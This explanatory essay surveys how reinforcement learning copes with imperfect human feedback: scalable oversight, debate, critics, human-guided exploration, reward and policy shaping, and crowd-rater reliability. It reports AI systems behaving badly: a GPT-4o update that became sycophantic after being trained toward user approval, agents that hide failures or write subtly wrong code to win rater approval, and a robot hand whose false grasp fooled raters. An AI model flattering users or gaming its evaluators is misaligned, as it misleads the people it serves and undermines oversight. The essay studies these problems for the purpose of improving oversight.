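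User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, and their reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, looked good. But the test measured how pleased users were, so it was unlikely to expose a model that had learned to please them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

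OpenAI presents its explanation as an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including changes to how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and OpenAI doesn't report testing each one alone, so we don't know how much user ratings contributed to the sycophancy. Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

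### Can help restore the rater's value?

The people who judged programs for Wen and colleagues already had some help, since they could run each program on any input they chose. This often exposed the wrong programs written before training, which typically failed the first test. It helped much less after training, which had favoured programs that pass simple tests. Running a program reveals an error only if the rater thinks to try an input that triggers it.

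A critic is a language model that points out possible flaws in another model's work, leaving the rater to decide whether they are real. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that such critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained critics that similarly helped people find bugs in code, but the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

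How good a critic has to be depends on how much the agent gains by hiding failures. In the CUDA example, the rater scores a hidden failure at −2 on average, but at −5 after learning of it. Suppose the critic uncovers a share c of hidden failures and the rater's suspicion otherwise stays at 50%. The average score for a hidden failure is then −2 − 3c. An openly recorded failure scores −4, so the critic must uncover more than two-thirds of hidden failures before the agent does better by recording them. A critic that uncovers half makes the rater's judgments more accurate, but the agent still scores higher by hiding its failures.

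In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models read a passage and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge couldn't read the passage, but the debaters could quote it, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges and weaker language models both chose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either answer.

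Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. This seems to conflict with the results of Wen and colleagues, who used questions from the same collection and found that more convincing arguments misled raters. The results probably differ because each debater has an opponent. A single model loses nothing by inventing a statistic that the rater has no time to check, but in a debate the other side gains by exposing it, and the software can show that a quotation is false. The rater lacks this protection if both debaters miss the decisive point, or if the dispute depends on something that neither can prove to a layperson.

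In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with language models instead of people as judges. Debate again did better than a single adviser. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, the results of that comparison were mixed. Debate may therefore be better at giving judges information they lack than at making up for their lack of skill.

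Even an ordinary conversation with an unreliable model can help. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult exam questions and timed reading questions, and let them consult a chatbot that often made mistakes. The participants did better than they did unaided and better than the chatbot alone, but not as well as experts. To benefit, a person must catch at least some of the chatbot's mistakes, and that ability declined in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

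Wen and colleagues note that most research on helping raters hasn't tested the help on subtle, misleading errors; the work of Saunders and colleagues is an exception. Finding the bugs a program happens to contain is a different test from finding the ones left after training has removed every bug the rater would notice. If developers train the agent on judgments made with a critic's help, the agent will tend to make errors that the critic also misses.

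Weak-to-strong training gives the rater no help and relies on the learner to make better use of poor labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) used a small language model in place of a human rater and trained a much larger model on its labels. The larger model usually became more accurate than the small one, probably because it already had much of the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly showed it which task to perform. It was still much less accurate than it would have been with correct labels. The results were weakest when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, which is the job of a reward model.

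No people took part in that experiment, and a small model's mistakes may differ from a person's. A capable learner can overcome mistakes in its labels that follow no pattern, but the raters in the robot-hand experiment made consistent mistakes. A learner that could recognise a false grasp could also work out that the raters would approve of it, and predicting their approval would match the labels better than predicting whether the hand had really grasped the object.

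## Can feedback guide an agent without defining its goal?

A reward defines success and guides the agent's search for it. When an agent trains on a reward model fitted to human judgments, those judgments serve both purposes, so a rater who overvalues hitting the ball affects both what the agent tries early on and what it ends up doing.

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) presents Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method that uses raters' answers to choose where the agent explores, while a goal fixed in advance defines success. Suppose a robot has to reach a spot three rooms away. A program can check whether the robot has arrived by comparing coordinates, but the coordinates don't show an untrained robot which door to take. A person looking at a floor plan can help it choose, even if they judge distances badly.

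### How Human Guided Exploration works

In HuGE, a goal is a state, meaning a description of the robot and its surroundings at one instant, such as the robot's position or a camera image. The policy receives the goal along with each observation, so one network can learn to reach many goals. Training repeats four steps:

1. A rater sees two states that the agent has visited, together with the goal, and picks the one nearer the goal. The rater can also answer "I don't know".
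2. A neural network learns from these answers to estimate how far any state is from the goal.
3. The software picks a visited state, usually one with a short estimated distance. The agent uses its current policy to return there, then takes random actions that may lead somewhere new.
4. The policy learns from the recordings, treating the states that the agent actually reached as if they had been its goals.

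The last step uses hindsight relabelling. If the robot sets out for the far room but ends up in the hallway, the recording still shows how to reach the hallway. Training makes the policy more likely to repeat those actions when the hallway is the goal. This resembles behavioural cloning, except that the agent copies its own actions. The recorded route works, though it may not be the shortest. As the agent explores further, it collects examples for more distant goals, and eventually for the real one.

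That last step doesn't use the raters' answers. A wrong answer may send the robot into the wrong room, but the recording will still be a correct example of how to get there. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, training continues with the existing distance estimates.

### Choosing where to return

Let d be the estimated distance from a visited state to the goal, so that a smaller d means nearer. The chance that the agent returns to that state is

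P(return to the state) = exp(−a × d) / (sum of exp(−a × d) over all visited states)

The number a sets how heavily the choice depends on the estimates. Suppose the agent has visited three states with estimated distances of 1, 2 and 4. If a is 1, it returns to them about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. If a is 3, it picks the nearest about 95% of the time, and if a is 0, it picks all three equally often. With a low value, the agent wastes time on distant states but has more chances to recover from a wrong estimate.

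The signs in the paper's equations are easy to misread. The text and the rule for choosing states both treat the network's output as a distance, with smaller numbers for nearer states. But the printed formula for fitting the network lacks the minus signs this requires, so it would give nearer states larger numbers. Anyone who combined the two equations as printed would send the agent away from the goal. A follow-up by Balsells, Torne and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback*, uses minus signs in both places:

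P(rater says state 1 is nearer) = exp(−d1) / (exp(−d1) + exp(−d2))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the negative of the distance in place of the reward.

### Results in simulation

Torne and colleagues tested HuGE on six simulated tasks. In Four Rooms and Maze, the agent had to find its way around walls. In Pusher, a robot arm had to push a puck past obstacles, and in Kitchen it had to open a sliding cabinet, a microwave and a hinged cabinet in that order. The last two tasks were to stack three blocks in the right order and to build a small castle from four pieces, both with a robot arm.

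A simulated rater made the comparisons using a hand-written measure of progress. The table shows the distance left to the goal at the end of training, averaged over four runs. The units differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The agents in the last column used the rater's measure directly as their reward.

| Task | HuGE | Hindsight relabelling alone | Reward model fitted to comparisons | Hand-written reward |
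|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Maze | 0.8 | 29.6 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pusher | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Kitchen | 0.67 | 11.72 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Block stacking | 0.0 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Castle | 0.36 | 12.87 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

HuGE came closest to the goal in every task except Maze, where the hand-written reward did better. Hindsight relabelling alone did badly because the policy had to extrapolate to goals unlike any it had reached before. In a maze, it tended to head straight for the target and walk into a wall. Another method, which sent the agent to rarely visited states without human guidance, came fairly close to the goal in Four Rooms, the only task on which the researchers tried it. But this kind of search also explores rooms that don't lead to the goal.

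The gap between HuGE and the reward model can't be credited entirely to separating the two jobs. The agents with a reward model were also trained with PPO, which generally needs more experience than HuGE's hindsight relabelling, and their reward model didn't take the goal as an input.

Fitting a distance model also saved human effort. In an earlier method, dynamical distance learning, a person picks the state for the agent to aim at, and the choice applies only to that state. HuGE's distance model can rank states that no rater has judged, so HuGE needed 40% to 59% fewer labels than the earlier method in Four Rooms, depending on how often the software requested them.

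### Crowd workers and a real robot

For the kitchen task, Torne and colleagues collected 2,678 comparisons from 109 people in 13 countries. They suggested that each person answer 30 questions, which took less than two minutes on average. The agent trained on these answers did better than one trained on simulated answers, perhaps because people noticed signs of progress that the hand-written measure left out.

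The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers' collaborators, and about 39% had a graduate or professional degree. They were non-experts in robot learning, but they knew what progress looked like because the instructions listed the three things the robot had to open and included a video of a successful attempt.

The researchers also trained a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with an arm, on two real-world tasks. One person gave about 130 labels while it learned to pick up and place socks, and 150 labels over six hours while it learned to draw the letter U. The sock task took 20 hours according to the main text, but about 30 according to the appendix. In both tasks, the researchers first trained the policy and the distance model on five imperfect demonstrations. A demonstration supplies comparisons without a rater, because its later states are usually nearer the goal. A 50-step demonstration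 yields 1,275 comparisons.

### Training without resets

HuGE assumes that every attempt begins from the same starting position. A simulation can be reset with one command, but in a living room someone has to carry the robot back. Balsells and colleagues removed this requirement in a system called GEAR, in which the robot alternates between trying to reach the goal and trying to return to its starting position.

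Without resets, the robot may be unable to get from its current state to the state nearest the goal. GEAR therefore checks how often its recordings contain a route from the current state to each candidate state, and removes candidates that fall below a threshold. It then applies the HuGE rule to the remaining candidates, or has the robot take random actions if there are none. On four simulated tasks, GEAR did considerably better than HuGE without resets, which often chose unreachable states and got trapped.

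Balsells and colleagues then trained two real robots with labels from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A TurtleBot learned to cross a furnished room from 453 labels that 40 people gave over eight hours. A robot arm learned to push a bowl across a table from 200 labels that 22 people gave in one hour, though someone had to nudge the bowl out of a corner about every half hour. Each robot started with about ten demonstrations.

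### Did expertise matter?

Balsells and colleagues also compared four sources of human labels in Four Rooms:

| Source | People | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers | 66 | 445 |
| Recruits from a university mailing list, mostly experts in computer science or robotics | 29 | 752 |
| One acquaintance with no background in either field | 1 | 327 |
| One expert who knew the algorithm | 1 | 341 |

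The researchers report that non-expert labels did not lower performance. This is good evidence that raters don't need to understand the learning system, but it is weaker evidence about people with poor judgment. Seeing which of two points is nearer a target takes no training. The researchers had also screened the workers, using four test questions with known answers and rejecting 12 of the 78 participants for not meeting the requirements.

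### Does wrong feedback only slow learning?

Torne and colleagues claim that wrong or missing feedback hampers exploration but the policy still converges to the best solution. They tested this in Four Rooms by adding random noise to the distances that the simulated rater compared. The agent started about 1.6 units from the goal and still reached it with noise of 1, but more slowly. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1 and affects each state independently, the rater would misjudge which state is closer to the goal in about 36% of pairs whose distances differ by 0.5, roughly the gap between neighbouring rooms.

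These errors were random, and a systematic one could do more damage. Raters might judge distance in a straight line, for example, so that a dead end behind a wall seems closer to the goal than the doorway that leads there. If the estimated distances are 1 and 6, the agent returns to the dead end about 148 times as often as to the doorway when a is 1, and more than three million times as often when a is 3. The agent would still succeed given unlimited time, which no real robot has.

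Random exploration must also complete the steps that the raters' guidance leaves out. In Four Rooms the agent chooses among nine actions, so a passage that requires five exact moves takes about 59,000 random attempts on average. Good guidance keeps this manageable because the agent can start just before the next difficult step. When the guidance is wrong, the agent may have to get through several such steps by chance.

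The agent must also be able to recover from its mistakes. In the drawing task, a stray stroke stayed on the board for the rest of the attempt, so the researchers had to limit random exploration. GEAR's comparison with HuGE shows that a badly chosen state can trap a robot that nobody resets. Balsells and colleagues also warn that real-world exploration can be unsafe. A robot heading for a badly chosen state could break something as well as lose time.

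Finally, the goal has to be a state. A stacked tower or a position in a room qualifies, but a backflip doesn't, because the robot looks much the same before and after it. The goal must also describe what people want. If the goal were a camera image of a hand around an object, the false grasp from the robot-hand experiment might match it, and better guidance would only help the agent find that grasp sooner.

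### Adding a reward without changing the best policy

Some tasks have a true reward that the agent can observe, but it comes too rarely to learn from. Engineers often add a smaller reward for progress, which is called reward shaping. This can create the same kind of trap as the reward pits in the Atari experiments. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal rode in circles instead, because it could collect the progress reward repeatedly.

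Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, give a form of shaping that avoids the problem. Someone assigns each state a number called its potential, Φ, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from one state to the next, it receives an extra reward of

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 1 beside a ladder and 0 away from it, and γ is 0.99. Walking to the ladder earns 0.99. Walking away costs 1, which counts as 0.99 because it happens one step later. The round trip therefore earns nothing, however often the agent repeats it.

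The same cancellation occurs on any route. Over two steps, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ1 − Φ0) + γ(γΦ2 − Φ1) = γ²Φ2 − Φ0

where Φ0, Φ1 and Φ2 are the potentials of the three states along the way. The middle potential disappears, and on a longer route all the potentials between the first and the last disappear too. The last one shrinks towards zero as the route gets longer, and if attempts end early, engineers can set the final potential to zero. What remains is −Φ0, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best.

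A non-expert could supply the potential, for example through HuGE's distance model, with Φ = −d. If they judge badly, the potential steers the agent towards the wrong places at first. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that, for several learning algorithms, this kind of shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. The person's opinion works as a first guess, which the agent corrects through experience. As with HuGE, the guarantee puts no limit on how long the correction will take.

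### Treating approval as evidence about the best action

People often find it easier to say "right" or "wrong" about an action than to score a whole situation. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), treat such labels as evidence about which action is best instead of turning them into rewards. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let n be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. The probability that the action is the best one is then

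C^n / (C^n + (1 − C)^n)

Suppose the rater is correct 60% of the time and has given an action five more approvals than disapprovals. The probability that the action is right is then 0.6^5 / (0.6^5 + 0.4^5), or about 0.88. Five approvals and no disapprovals give the same result as 50 approvals and 45 disapprovals. If the rater is correct half the time, the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels they give.

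The agent also learns action probabilities from the task's reward, and it multiplies these by the probabilities from the labels. Suppose the labels give turning left a probability of 0.88, while the agent's own experience gives it 0.3. The products for left and right are about 0.26 and 0.08, so the agent turns left about 76% of the time. If further experience lowers its own estimate for left to 0.01, it turns left about 7% of the time.

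This correction fails if the rater keeps making the same mistake. After 20 net approvals, the agent in the example would turn left about 97% of the time, even if its own estimate were still 0.01. The formula assumes that the rater's errors are independent, so it counts repeated errors as strong evidence. Policy shaping therefore lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, which holds whatever potentials a person chooses.

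Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, using a simulated rater that made random errors. A score of 0 meant the agent did no better than when it learned without feedback. When the rater labeled every action correctly, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while the best method that turned labels into rewards or values scored 0.58 and 0.16. When the rater labeled half the actions and was correct 80% of the time, policy shaping scored higher than that alternative in Frogger (0.22 versus 0.09) but lower in Pac-Man (0.13 versus 0.25).

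The agent also needs an estimate of C, which is hard to get for a real person. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later used a neural network to label situations that no rater had judged. Their method matched or beat the alternatives on average, again in simulation.

### Learning from the moments when a person takes over

A person supervising a robot can take the controls when something goes wrong. DAgger, a family of imitation-learning methods, trains the policy to copy what the person does next, so the person has to act well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the timing of the takeover instead. The agent receives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and it learns to avoid takeovers through ordinary reinforcement learning.

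Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while one trained to avoid takeovers can learn to slow down earlier, so the driver never has to step in. The person's actions don't have to be near-optimal, but their decisions about when to step in must track how badly the agent is doing.

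The simulated experiments separate these two abilities. One policy, which can be poor, determines what the simulated person does after taking over. A separate estimate of how good each action is determines when they take over, usually with a probability of about 95% once the agent's action is worse than their own by more than a set margin. According to Luo and colleagues, RLIF performed two to three times better on average than the best version of DAgger, and its lead grew as the person's actions got worse. They also tested RLIF on real robot-arm tasks, including inserting a part, with a human supervisor who took over using a 3D mouse.

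RLIF doesn't require the person to be skilled at the task, but their judgment still defines the goal because the agent has no other reward. If the supervisor steps in only to prevent collisions, a robot can earn the maximum reward by standing still. If they regularly interrupt a safe manoeuvre because it looks dangerous, the robot learns to avoid it. In potential-based shaping and policy shaping, the agent also has a task reward, which can counteract such errors.

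### Guiding a four-legged robot

In 2025, Schiavi and colleagues collected corrections, such as "more to the left", to steer an agent that also had a task reward. In their navigation task, a four-legged robot received 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The learned corrections adjusted the robot's actions only in every second training attempt, and stopped after a set number of attempts. If a correction led to a collision, the robot still lost 10 points, so it could learn that the correction was bad.

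The physical ANYmal robot that later ran the obstacle courses used a policy trained entirely in simulation. The researchers attribute its minor scrapes to the simplified body shape used in the simulation. They judged these runs by watching them and report no success rate. The TurtleBot that Balsells and colleagues trained is stronger evidence for learning on a physical robot, since it practised in the room where it had to work.

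Schiavi and colleagues also used corrections to change a policy after training. In a simulated corridor, the original policy passed obstacles on the left and right equally often. After about 500 corrections, it passed them on the researchers' preferred side 96% of the time and reached the goal in 83% of attempts, compared with 80% before. The task reward didn't favour either side, and the policy was no longer learning from it, so the corrections defined what the robot should do. If the researchers had preferred an unsafe side, the robot would have followed that choice too.

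## Can many non-experts replace one expert?

Suppose three raters judge the same pair of clips, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right another 38.4%, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such raters, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. If each rater is right only 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 40 raters to match one expert who is right 90% of the time.

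Voting uses several labels on one pair, and those labels could have gone to new pairs instead. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 10.4% reduces the number of pairs needed by a factor of about 1.7, according to the earlier formula for flipped labels. But each pair takes three labels, so the total number of labels rises by about 70%. Voting can still be worthwhile, because wrong labels often do more damage than the formula predicts.

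### When raters make the same mistakes

Raters who watch the same clips, read the same instructions and share the same habits will often be wrong together. Let r be the correlation between two raters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The average answer of n raters is then only as steady as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent raters. With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters carry the information of about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred carry the information of about 3.3. No crowd of any size can exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3.

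Correlated errors also limit how accurate a vote can be. Suppose that five raters are each right 80% of the time, but all five are wrong on the same tenth of the pairs. On the remaining pairs, they err independently and each is right about 89% of the time. Their majority vote is then right on 89% of all pairs, compared with 94.2% if all their errors were independent. Adding more such raters could not raise accuracy above 90%.

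Taking a vote among non-experts doesn't correct a mistake they all share. In OpenAI's robot-hand experiment, every rater saw the same flat image, so a thousand of them would probably have approved the false grasp too.

### Estimating reliability without known answers

If developers know which raters are reliable, they can give those raters' votes more weight. They could use test questions to find out, but they may not have correct answers for a new behaviour. In that case, they can estimate reliability from how often the raters agree with one another.

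Let a rater's edge be 2 × accuracy − 1, so a perfect rater has an edge of 1 and someone who guesses has an edge of 0. If two raters' errors are independent and equally likely whichever clip is better, then

2 × (how often they agree) − 1 = edge of one × edge of the other

Suppose A and B agree on 66% of pairs, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. The products of their edges are 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of A's edge, so A's edge is 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives an accuracy of 70% for B and 60% for C.

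A simple majority of these three is right only 83.4% of the time, less often than A alone. A weighted vote avoids this by letting A outvote B and C.

The method fails if most raters share an error. Suppose A is always right, while B and C share a misconception that makes them both wrong on the same 30% of pairs. B and C then agree every time, and each agrees with A 70% of the time. The calculation therefore reverses their accuracies, giving 100% for B and C and 70% for A.

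Agreement also can't show whether the whole group is right or wrong. Three raters with accuracies of 10%, 30% and 40% would agree with one another exactly as often as A, B and C in the first example. These methods therefore have to assume that most raters do better than chance.

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) uses this approach to train agents. It measures how the answers of every two raters vary together, then finds the weight for each rater that best explains the pattern. The weighted vote on each comparison becomes a single label for the reward model.

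Tests of the weighting method used simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most of whom were wrong 15% to 40% of the time. The weighted labels were more accurate than a simple majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, and nearly always more accurate than the crowd's best member. The improvement over a simple majority was usually no more than four percentage points, and was largest when the raters differed most in reliability.

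In a crowd of 15 where the weighted labels were about four points more accurate than the other kind, they also produced better agents on three walking and running tasks. In a crowd where the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, the agents differed little. The simulated raters made their random mistakes independently, as the method assumes. The method also needs every rater to label every pair, so a crowd of 15 gives 15 labels for each one used to train the reward model.

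### A trust weight for each rater

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate reliability without asking two people about the same pair. Their method gives each rater a trust weight, t, and puts it into the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t × (R1 − R2)))

If the reward model scores one clip a point higher than another, a rater with a trust weight of 1 should choose the higher-scoring clip 73% of the time. That falls to 50% at a weight of 0 and 27% at a weight of −1.

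Training adjusts the reward model and the trust weights together. A rater's weight goes up if they tend to choose the clips the reward model scores higher. It moves towards zero if their choices are unrelated to the scores, and becomes negative if they tend to choose the lower-scoring clips. The software rescales the weights so that the largest has an absolute value of 1, and further reduces the influence of raters whose weights are close to zero.

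A consistently wrong rater can still be useful if the software gives their answers a negative weight, which reverses them. Someone who picks the worse clip 90% of the time is then as informative as someone who picks the better clip 90% of the time. Weighting can't make random answers useful, because they contain no information about which clip is better.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on Walker with five simulated raters and 500 comparisons. With two reliable raters and three random ones, the agent scored 263. Replacing one of the random raters with a consistently wrong one raised the score to 533. The same replacement helped in three of the four mixtures where they could test it, but the average benefit shrank with more comparisons and was gone by 3,000.

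The method also did well on a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. With three reliable raters and one who was consistently wrong, the agent succeeded about 85% of the time. PEBBLE, which treats all raters as equally reliable, stayed near zero, and RIME, the filter described earlier, succeeded about half as often as the new method. RIME evaluates each label separately, so it was not designed for a rater who is consistently wrong. When the fourth rater gave random answers instead, the methods differed less.

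More feedback helped when the poor feedback was random, but it did not make up for consistently wrong raters when they dominated the group. With two reliable raters and three random ones, the agent performed well after 3,000 to 5,000 comparisons.

The method also needs most raters to be reliable. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust weight leaves the predictions unchanged, so the comparisons fit the correct goal and its opposite equally well. To choose between them, the software starts with equal trust in everyone and a reward model that scores all clips the same, so the larger group determines which goal it learns. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who was consistently wrong, it learned the correct goal every time, but it never did so with one reliable rater and three who were consistently wrong.

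Few raters are wrong about everything, although one who mixed up the left and right buttons would be. A more typical rater judges most clips well but overvalues one feature, such as hitting the ball. A single trust weight can't correct this bias because it applies to all the rater's answers. Hosseini and colleagues leave situation-dependent trust weights to future work.

### Which actions to ask about

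If human time is limited, the software can save it for the decisions the agent is least sure about. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) combines this with estimates of each rater's reliability. It extends the policy-shaping method of Griffith and colleagues, which requires the rater's accuracy to be set in advance, by estimating that accuracy during training.

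Four simulated raters were correct 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. In one task, the agent gave insulin to simulated people with type 1 diabetes. The table shows how much of the time their blood glucose stayed in the target range during training.

| Simulated person | No human feedback | Questions about random actions | Questions about uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
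| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the gain came from having feedback, and choosing which questions to ask added five to eight points. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing the questions made almost no difference. Erskine and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a poor way to choose questions in that game because an agent may be unsure between several acceptable actions.

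In a small version of Pac-Man, agents that assumed a rater was correct 80% of the time did badly when the rater's true accuracy was different. Agents that estimated the rater's accuracy did well in all cases, though agents that assumed 80% did best when that assumption was right.

As in the original method, the agents also received the task's own reward, which can counteract an error that all the raters share. The experiments used a simple algorithm that stores values in a table, so they don't show how well the method would work with a deep network.

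### Choosing whom to ask

A rater may be an expert on one part of a task and unreliable on another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, simulated four specialists, each reliable for a different range of behaviour. On Walker, an agent trained with PEBBLE scored 259 when the software picked a specialist at random for each question, and 890 when it picked the one who knew most about the clips. On a pole-balancing task, the same change raised the score from 396 to 756, though results varied widely between runs.

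Some pairs of clips fell outside every specialist's range, for instance when each clip belonged to a different specialist. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoided this. It raised the Walker score slightly, to 950, but lowered the pole-balancing score to 580, perhaps because many of the answers were uninformative.

The software in this study knew exactly how reliable each specialist was on each question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this would not be possible with real people, so the results show how much choosing the right person could help but don't show how to find that person.

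A less reliable rater is sometimes the better one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that a rater's mistakes reveal how close two options are. A perfect rater always picks the better clip, whether its reward is higher by 0.5 or by 2. A rater who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks it 62% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second, so repeated answers show the size of the gap.

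In simulations with 21 raters, the method first asked reliable raters, to learn which features were good or bad, and then less reliable ones, to learn how much each feature mattered. This worked better than always asking the most reliable rater. However, it requires knowing each rater's reliability, and it works only if people make more mistakes when the options are close in quality. If someone presses the wrong button 10% of the time, whatever the clips show, those mistakes don't indicate how much better one clip is than the other.

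In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) also study when to ask for feedback at all. In their main example, a program recommends conferences to a student who wants relevant research papers. Each day it can either make a recommendation or ask one of three simulated professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant. One professor answers at random, one does barely better, and one is highly accurate. Asking costs no money, but the program gives up that day's recommendation.

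The method plans several steps ahead and asks for feedback only when the answer is likely to change its recommendations. It earned more than programs that gathered feedback for a fixed period and then stopped, but those programs asked only the middle professor, who would prefer a paper with a relevance of 8 to one with a relevance of 1 only 52% of the time. Comparing the method with a version that asked a random professor better tests the choice of rater. That version earned less and usually failed to identify the best conference.

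They also applied the method to simulated vaccine trials, in which medical tests replaced the raters and each test had a price. It was the only method that both found the best vaccine and reduced infections during the trial. A program that vaccinated people at random without testing anyone scored slightly higher on average, probably because it avoided the cost of testing, but it never identified the best vaccine.

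The flipped-label formula gives a rough way to weigh price against reliability. If a specialist is wrong 5% of the time and a crowd worker 30%, one specialist label is worth about five crowd labels. At the wages used earlier, about $100 an hour for the specialist and $7 for the crowd worker, the specialist's label costs about 14 times as much if both work at the same speed. The crowd is then the better buy, but only if its workers' errors are independent.

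### When raters want different things

All these methods assume that each question has one right answer, which isn't true when people want different things from a robot. Suppose a clip scores 0.9 for stability and 0.2 for speed. Someone who gives stability 80% of the weight and speed 20% values it at 0.76, while someone with the reverse weights values it at 0.34. If both call a clip good when its value is above 0.5, they will disagree about this one even though neither has made a mistake.

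A vote would discard the minority's answer. A trust weight could be worse, because if someone wants the opposite of what most people want, the software may reverse their answers and count them as support for the majority.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, look for groups of people who want similar things. They simulated 30 users who gave different weights to three qualities, such as energy use, posture and a regular gait. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips as good or bad. The method has three stages:

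1. A network learns to predict how the robot will move next, using recordings without any labels. This teaches it to represent movement without being affected by labelling errors.
2. The software assigns each user to the group whose reward model best predicts their labels, then retrains each group's model mainly on its members' labels. It repeats these steps as the groups take shape.
3. Each group's reward model trains one policy.

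Policies trained for three or five groups of users satisfied users better on average than one policy for everybody or a separate policy for each user. The least satisfied 30% of users were also better off. This held for all four simulated robots when the labels had no errors, and largely held when errors changed 16% or 28% of them. A single reward model has to fit conflicting labels, while a separate model for each user has too few labels to learn from.

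Kim and colleagues also have a practical reason for keeping the number of policies small. A company that sells powered exoskeletons has to test the software and analyse its risks, which would be a heavy burden if every customer had a different policy. By choosing the number of groups, the company also decides how much individual variation to ignore.

Clips that force a choice between two goals are more useful for finding groups of raters who disagree. Chhan and colleagues simulated 15 raters of a hopping robot; 11 wanted it to move forward quickly and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, some clips were better for speed and others for height, and the raters' weights fell into two clear groups. Later the robot did both well in the same clips, so the two sides gave the same answers and the groups disappeared.

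Even then, as in the ball example, comparisons alone can't show whether a consistent minority wants something different or shares a misconception.

### Expert and crowd labels for language models

Developers of language models usually pool many people's answers as if one person had given them. Freedman et al. point out that Stiennon et al., Ouyang et al., and Bai et al. (2022) all did this, although the hired raters and the researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

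Those figures don't show how often the raters were wrong. If the researchers were always right, the raters were right 63% to 77% of the time. If both groups were equally reliable and made independent errors, each was right about 75% to 87% of the time. If some disagreements were about taste, both groups may have been more accurate than either calculation suggests.

Developers can train ordinary raters as well as hire experts. According to Daniels-Koch and Freedman, Stiennon and colleagues trained some raters to specialise in summaries of Reddit posts and others in summaries of CNN news. Freedman and colleagues write that annotation platforms now mix crowd workers with experts in particular fields, and that the choice between them matters most where safety is at stake, because experts are more reliable but scarce and expensive.

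Methods that estimate rater reliability are also used with language models. Hosseini and colleagues describe RE-PO, a 2026 method that estimates how reliable each rater is and how likely each label is to be correct, then gives more weight to the more credible labels. This can reduce the effect of careless raters, but like other methods based on agreement, it could treat a widely shared error as correct.

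In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after giving users' good ratings more weight than the doubts of some expert testers. The updated model was sycophantic, and more ratings would not have exposed this if users tended to favour agreeable answers for the same reasons. If the correlation between users' errors is 0.3, going from 100 users to 1,000 adds the equivalent of less than a tenth of an independent opinion, while one equally reliable tester whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds a whole one.
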